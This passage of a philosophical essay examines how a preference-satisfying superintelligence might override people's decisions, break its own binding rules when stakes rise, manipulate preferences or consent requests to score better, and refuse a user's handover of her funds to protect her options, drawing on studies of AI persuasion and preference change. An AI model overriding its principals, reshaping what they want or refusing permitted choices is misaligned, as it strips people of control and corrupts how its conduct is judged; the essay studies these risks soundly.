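A defender of preference satisfaction might reply that this interference wouldn't be arbitrary, because the system's only goal makes it follow what people want. If the saver objected to something it did, it would count her objection. But a citizen who objects to a government can go to court or vote against it, and citizens together can remove it. The saver, by contrast, depends entirely on the system keeping its goal and understanding her correctly.

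The objection is weaker against a system whose goal could never change. People don't usually feel dominated by gravity, and such a system would also have no whims. But unlike gravity, it would still judge each person's decisions and sometimes rule against them.

Suppose someone wants the kind of freedom Pettit describes. In one future, a superintelligence has the power to overrule her and never uses it. In another, nothing has that power, and her life goes exactly the same way. If she prefers the second future, she has a procedural preference, and Russell's definition covers it. To satisfy this preference, the system would have to give up its power over her, for example by leaving people a working way to shut it down. Ruling more kindly or leaving her more decisions would not remove that power.

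That would require everyone else to give up a lot. The power that lets the system overrule her may also let it cure her neighbours' diseases, and they want the cures. Even if the system stopped dealing with her, it could still interfere with her life for as long as it served them. So her freedom in Pettit's sense would need to matter enough to her, and to people like her, to outweigh much of what everyone else wants from the system.

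It's unclear how many people would care this much. Dislike of interference explained most players' bids in Neri and Rommeswinkel's auction experiment, but Ferreira and colleagues found no clear sign of it in their delegation game. Both experiments compared someone who would decide with someone who wouldn't, and neither tested whether people would prefer no power at all to a power that holds back.

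### Binding itself to a rule

People who side with Bob against his doctor may prefer that nobody weigh their decisions one by one. If so, a system that satisfies preferences has a reason to stop weighing those decisions. Groll leaves room for this in a footnote, where he says that Bob's authority might itself rest on the good that comes of giving patients like him the final say. He traces the idea to Mill, Rawls and Raz but takes no side on it. A hospital could adopt a rule of consent because it improves patients' lives, and its doctors could then follow the rule without asking whether it helps in each case.

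A superintelligence could likewise adopt a rule that certain decisions belong to the person, whatever it expects her to choose. How much she would lose depends on which decisions the rule covers. In the ten-decision example, a superintelligence that judges case by case takes six decisions from the woman. Even after subtracting the 16.7 points she places on making each of those decisions herself, she is about 1,590 points better off than if she made all ten. A rule leaving her all ten would therefore satisfy her preferences better only if the rule itself were worth more than 1,590 points to her, which is a lot given that her own choices in the ten decisions are worth 1,000 points in total.

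A rule that covered everything except the two decisions with the largest gains would lose only about 223 points. The system might therefore offer her firm authority over most of her life and keep its discretion where the most is at stake. The exceptions would have to be kinds of decision that she can recognise, such as emergency surgery. If the rule instead made an exception for any decision where the system expected to do much better, the system would still be weighing her preference case by case.

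It also matters who interprets the rule. If the system decides what counts as an emergency, it gets some of its discretion back. A human court could decide instead, but the system would have to obey the court even when it thought the court was wrong.

### When it would break the rule

Suppose a woman would value living under a binding rule against overriding her decisions at 150 points a year for the next forty years. Each year there is a 1% chance that overriding one of her decisions would be worth 10,000 points, even after allowing for her wish to make it herself. Over forty years she gains 6,000 points from the rule and loses 4,000 on average, so the system should adopt it.

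Such a decision comes up in the tenth year. If the system breaks the rule, she gains 10,000 points and loses at most 150 for each of the thirty remaining years, or 4,500. Even if the breach also spoiled the ten years she has already lived under the rule, she would lose only 6,000. A system still free to compare the gain with the loss will break the rule.

The woman can work out in advance that the rule would protect her only until the stakes were high enough, so it would be worth less than 150 points a year to her from the beginning. To give her the full value, the system would have to make itself unable to break the rule while it still expected the rule to benefit her on average. People do something similar when they sign a contract they know they may later want to escape. A system that did this would be satisfying her preferences, and her decision would be final from then on, even in the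 tenth year, when it left her 10,000 points worse off.

Even if the system didn't bind itself to the rule, it would keep it in ordinary cases. It wouldn't stop her from choosing a house worth 50 points less than the one it would have found, because she would lose far more than 50 points from the breach. So even a breakable rule would protect her better than case-by-case weighing, as long as she cares a great deal about a single breach. If she would mind one breach in a thousand decisions only a thousandth as much as losing the rule altogether, she would lose about 6 points from each breach, and the system would break the rule often.

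Whether she discovers a breach can also matter, depending on why she values the rule. If she values it because it lets her plan and feel secure, a breach she never discovers does her no harm. If she wants to be under the rule, and not just to believe that she is, the breach harms her equally whether or not she finds out. This is the same distinction as the one between real and fake control.

A system that might be wrong about her would take a risk by binding itself to the rule permanently. She may value the rule at 50 points a year rather than 150, or come to hate it. The obvious safeguard is to let her release the system from the rule whenever she likes. She would then both make the decisions and decide whether to keep making them.

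One could instead give the system a different goal. *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences*, an online essay, argues that valuing autonomy isn't by itself a reason to reject maximising, because one can maximise respect for people's choices about their own lives. A machine with this goal would have no reason to overrule Bob for his own good, but it would overrule him if this prevented other people from overruling two patients like him. This approach also avoids the original problem only by giving up the goal of satisfying all human preferences as fully as possible.

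### Asking first

A simpler rule would be for the system to ask first. It would act in a person's place only with her informed consent, which means that she wants it to act and understands what will follow. If she refused, it would not act, however large a gain it expected.

She might lose very little under such a rule. If she knows her own preferences and believes what the system tells her, she will agree to hand over a decision whenever that serves her preferences better. She then loses only the gains she turns down by mistake or out of stubbornness. In the ten-decision example, if she refused one good offer in ten at random, she would lose about 159 points on average, a tenth of what she would lose by making all ten decisions herself.

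The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related proposal in *Approval-directed agents* (2014). His AI would take whichever action its user would rate most highly if she thought about it at length, rather than try to work out what she wants from life and pursue that. If she would disapprove of its buying funds for her without asking, it wouldn't buy them, and it could know she would disapprove without a complete theory of her preferences.

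This is closer to consent than to maximising her inferred preferences, but it still relies on a forecast. What she would say after long thought may differ from what she says today. If an adviser acted on his prediction of the saver's considered opinion, she could still complain that he hadn't asked her, even if he predicted it well. The more an AI relies on imagined approval, the more it resembles the doctor who has decided that Bob wouldn't want the operation.

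Real consent has its own difficulties. An unconscious patient can't give it. Many actions affect thousands of people, some of whom would refuse. A superintelligence's plans might be too complicated for anyone to understand, in which case consent to them wouldn't be informed. Most importantly, the system would write the request for consent and could choose the words most likely to get a yes.

### Changing the preference it weighs

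Every arrangement discussed so far has the same problem. A weight, a rule that the person can cancel and a rule of consent all depend on what she wants, and the system can change that.

A superintelligence might weaken people's wish to decide for themselves without trying to. A saver whose investments have been managed automatically for ten years may lose interest in choosing them. Russell's answer, that the machines will know we don't want to be enfeebled, works only while we still feel that way. If people gradually become comfortable with being helped, the system will respect their preferences at every stage and still end up making most of their decisions.

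Russell has since studied this problem with Carroll, Foote and others. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), they point out that most methods for aligning AI treat a person's preferences as fixed. They extend the standard mathematical model of an AI acting in the world so that the AI's actions can change the person's preferences as well as her circumstances. The model then no longer determines which of her preferences should be used to judge the result.

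In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob (not Groll's patient) conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would hate to see them at first, and he rates the first showing at −100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment breaks even after the second showing and comes out ahead after the third, so it will convert him if it can plan that far ahead.

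The saver's wish to choose could go the same way. Suppose that choosing is worth $1,500 a year to her, and that the system could earn her $1,000 a year more. If it takes over, she is $500 worse off in the first year. But suppose that after a year without choosing, she would hardly miss it, and would value it at only $200. She is then $800 a year better off for as long as the system carries on. Whether it should have taken over depends on whose preference counts:

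| The preference that judges all ten years | Result of taking over, compared with letting her choose |
|---|---|
| The one she had at the start | −$5,000 |
| The one she has in each year | +$6,700 |
| The one she has at the end | +$8,000 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems lean towards the last two rows. Systems that recommend videos and learn from clicks are judged by the preferences the viewer has when she clicks, which earlier recommendations may have changed. Chatbots learn from ratings people give after reading an answer, when it may already have influenced them. The match with the rows is only approximate, but it suggests that a system can learn to change people's preferences because doing so earns better scores, even if nobody designed it to.

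### Fewer options, without any bad intentions

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, make the stronger claim that an AI that only tries to do what people intend will tend to erode their agency. They define agency, roughly, as having many worthwhile goals to choose from and the means to reach them. They argue that simple goals are easier to satisfy than complicated ones, so it is efficient for a system that can influence people to simplify their goals. The AI need not seek power for this to happen.

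They illustrate this with a simulation in which a person repeatedly chooses between four options. The options are equally rewarding in the long run, but the value of each drifts at random. An AI recommends an option each time and slightly raises the value of the one it recommends. An online summary, also called *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, reports that the AI's push was only 1/200 as strong as the random drift. Even so, within 10,000 steps the person was choosing one option almost every time. The result was similar when the AI worked from a fixed record of the person's original values.

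The simulation shows how a small, steady push can beat a much larger random one, but it doesn't show that AI assistants will do this to people. The researchers assumed that recommending an option makes it more valuable, and the simulated person had no wish to keep several options open. She earned more with the AI than without it, and her choices became less varied, which is a loss only if she wants variety.

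A reader of the summary objected that wanting good options is a typical human value, so an AI that learned human values would learn to protect those options. The reply was that human values are flexible and that nothing in our biology stops people from losing their agency bit by bit. Both points can be true, because a system would count people's wish for options while they had it, but counting it wouldn't keep them from losing that wish.

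Mitelut and colleagues therefore propose that an AI should score each action twice, once for how much people would approve of it and once for its effect on their agency. An action that made one of a person's goals harder to reach would incur a penalty, possibly one so large that no benefit could make up for it. With a moderate penalty, the system would weigh agency along with everything else, but with an unlimited one it would protect people's options even from their own choices. It might refuse the saver who wanted to hand over her funds for good, because she would be giving up an option. Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems rather than people to judge effects on agency, since people can't foresee them. This might preserve people's options, but the system would decide how much control they should have.

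### How persuasive AI already is

A system can also change what people want by talking to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. Of the people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

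In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI each tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it can fit into a conversation. When the experimenters made it write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and found both about equally persuasive. This matters for informed consent because someone may feel well informed after a conversation that mostly overwhelmed her.

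The effects faded, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. They also found no lasting effect on donations after about four and a half months. Nobody was trying to persuade these people to give up a decision, and a person's wish to run her own life is probably deeper than her opinion of a policy. But each conversation lasted only about 15 minutes, and an assistant that talks to someone every day can repeat itself before the effect wears off.

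A rule that an AI must write briefly and slowly would remove the advantage these AIs have, but it would do less to restrain a superintelligence, which might need only a few words.

### The earlier preference or the later one?

The system can't have tampered with the earlier preference, but always following that preference would stop people from changing their minds. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. Someone who values Alice's authority over her own life could argue for following either instruction.

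Following a person's earlier preference can also lead her into a life she will hate. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An AI that judged everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, a woman who is determined to make every decision herself might be worn out by it within a few years, and she wouldn't be grateful to an AI that still held her to that preference.

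Relying on the later preference is worse in one respect, because it rewards the system for producing a preference that is easy to satisfy. By doing so, the system can control how its own conduct is judged. It could teach the saver to dislike choosing, or to love choices that make no difference and then give her plenty of them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find problems with all of them. One is to use the preferences people would have had if the AI had done nothing. This seems fair to a saver who has just started using the system, but it would be hard to apply to her grandchildren, who have never known a world without it. Another is to limit how far ahead the system plans, so that it gains nothing by slowly changing people's preferences. This rules out some kinds of influence but not quick ones, and it makes the system less useful.

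Their most cautious proposal lets the AI act only if every version of the person that could result would prefer this to the AI doing nothing. This protects the saver, because the woman who values choosing at $1,500 would object to the AI taking over. It also prevents the AI from helping in many cases where possible versions of a person would disagree, including the conspiracy example, where it can only do nothing.

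Carroll and colleagues add that the mathematics can't settle which changes are legitimate, since the same numbers can describe a person being corrupted and a person being taught. A patient who learns to trust a good doctor and a saver who slides into dependence may both stop caring much about a decision they once valued highly. The two cases differ in how the change happened, such as whether the patient saw evidence that the doctor was good.

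When the system has weakened someone's wish to decide for themselves, there is a case for giving the earlier wish more weight. That wish limits what the system may do, and the limit does little if the system can remove it by making people stop caring. But people should be able to accept such a change knowingly. The saver might agree to let the system choose her funds after it had told her that in a year she probably wouldn't want the choice back. She would then have accepted the change based on the preferences she had before it.

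The system could also check whether she had permanently lost the wish to choose. Every few years it could hand the funds back, let her choose for a year, and ask her again. If she had practised choosing and still gladly gave it up, habit would explain less of her later preference. The test is imperfect, since a year of choosing also forms habits, and someone who has forgotten how to choose may find the year unpleasant for that reason alone.
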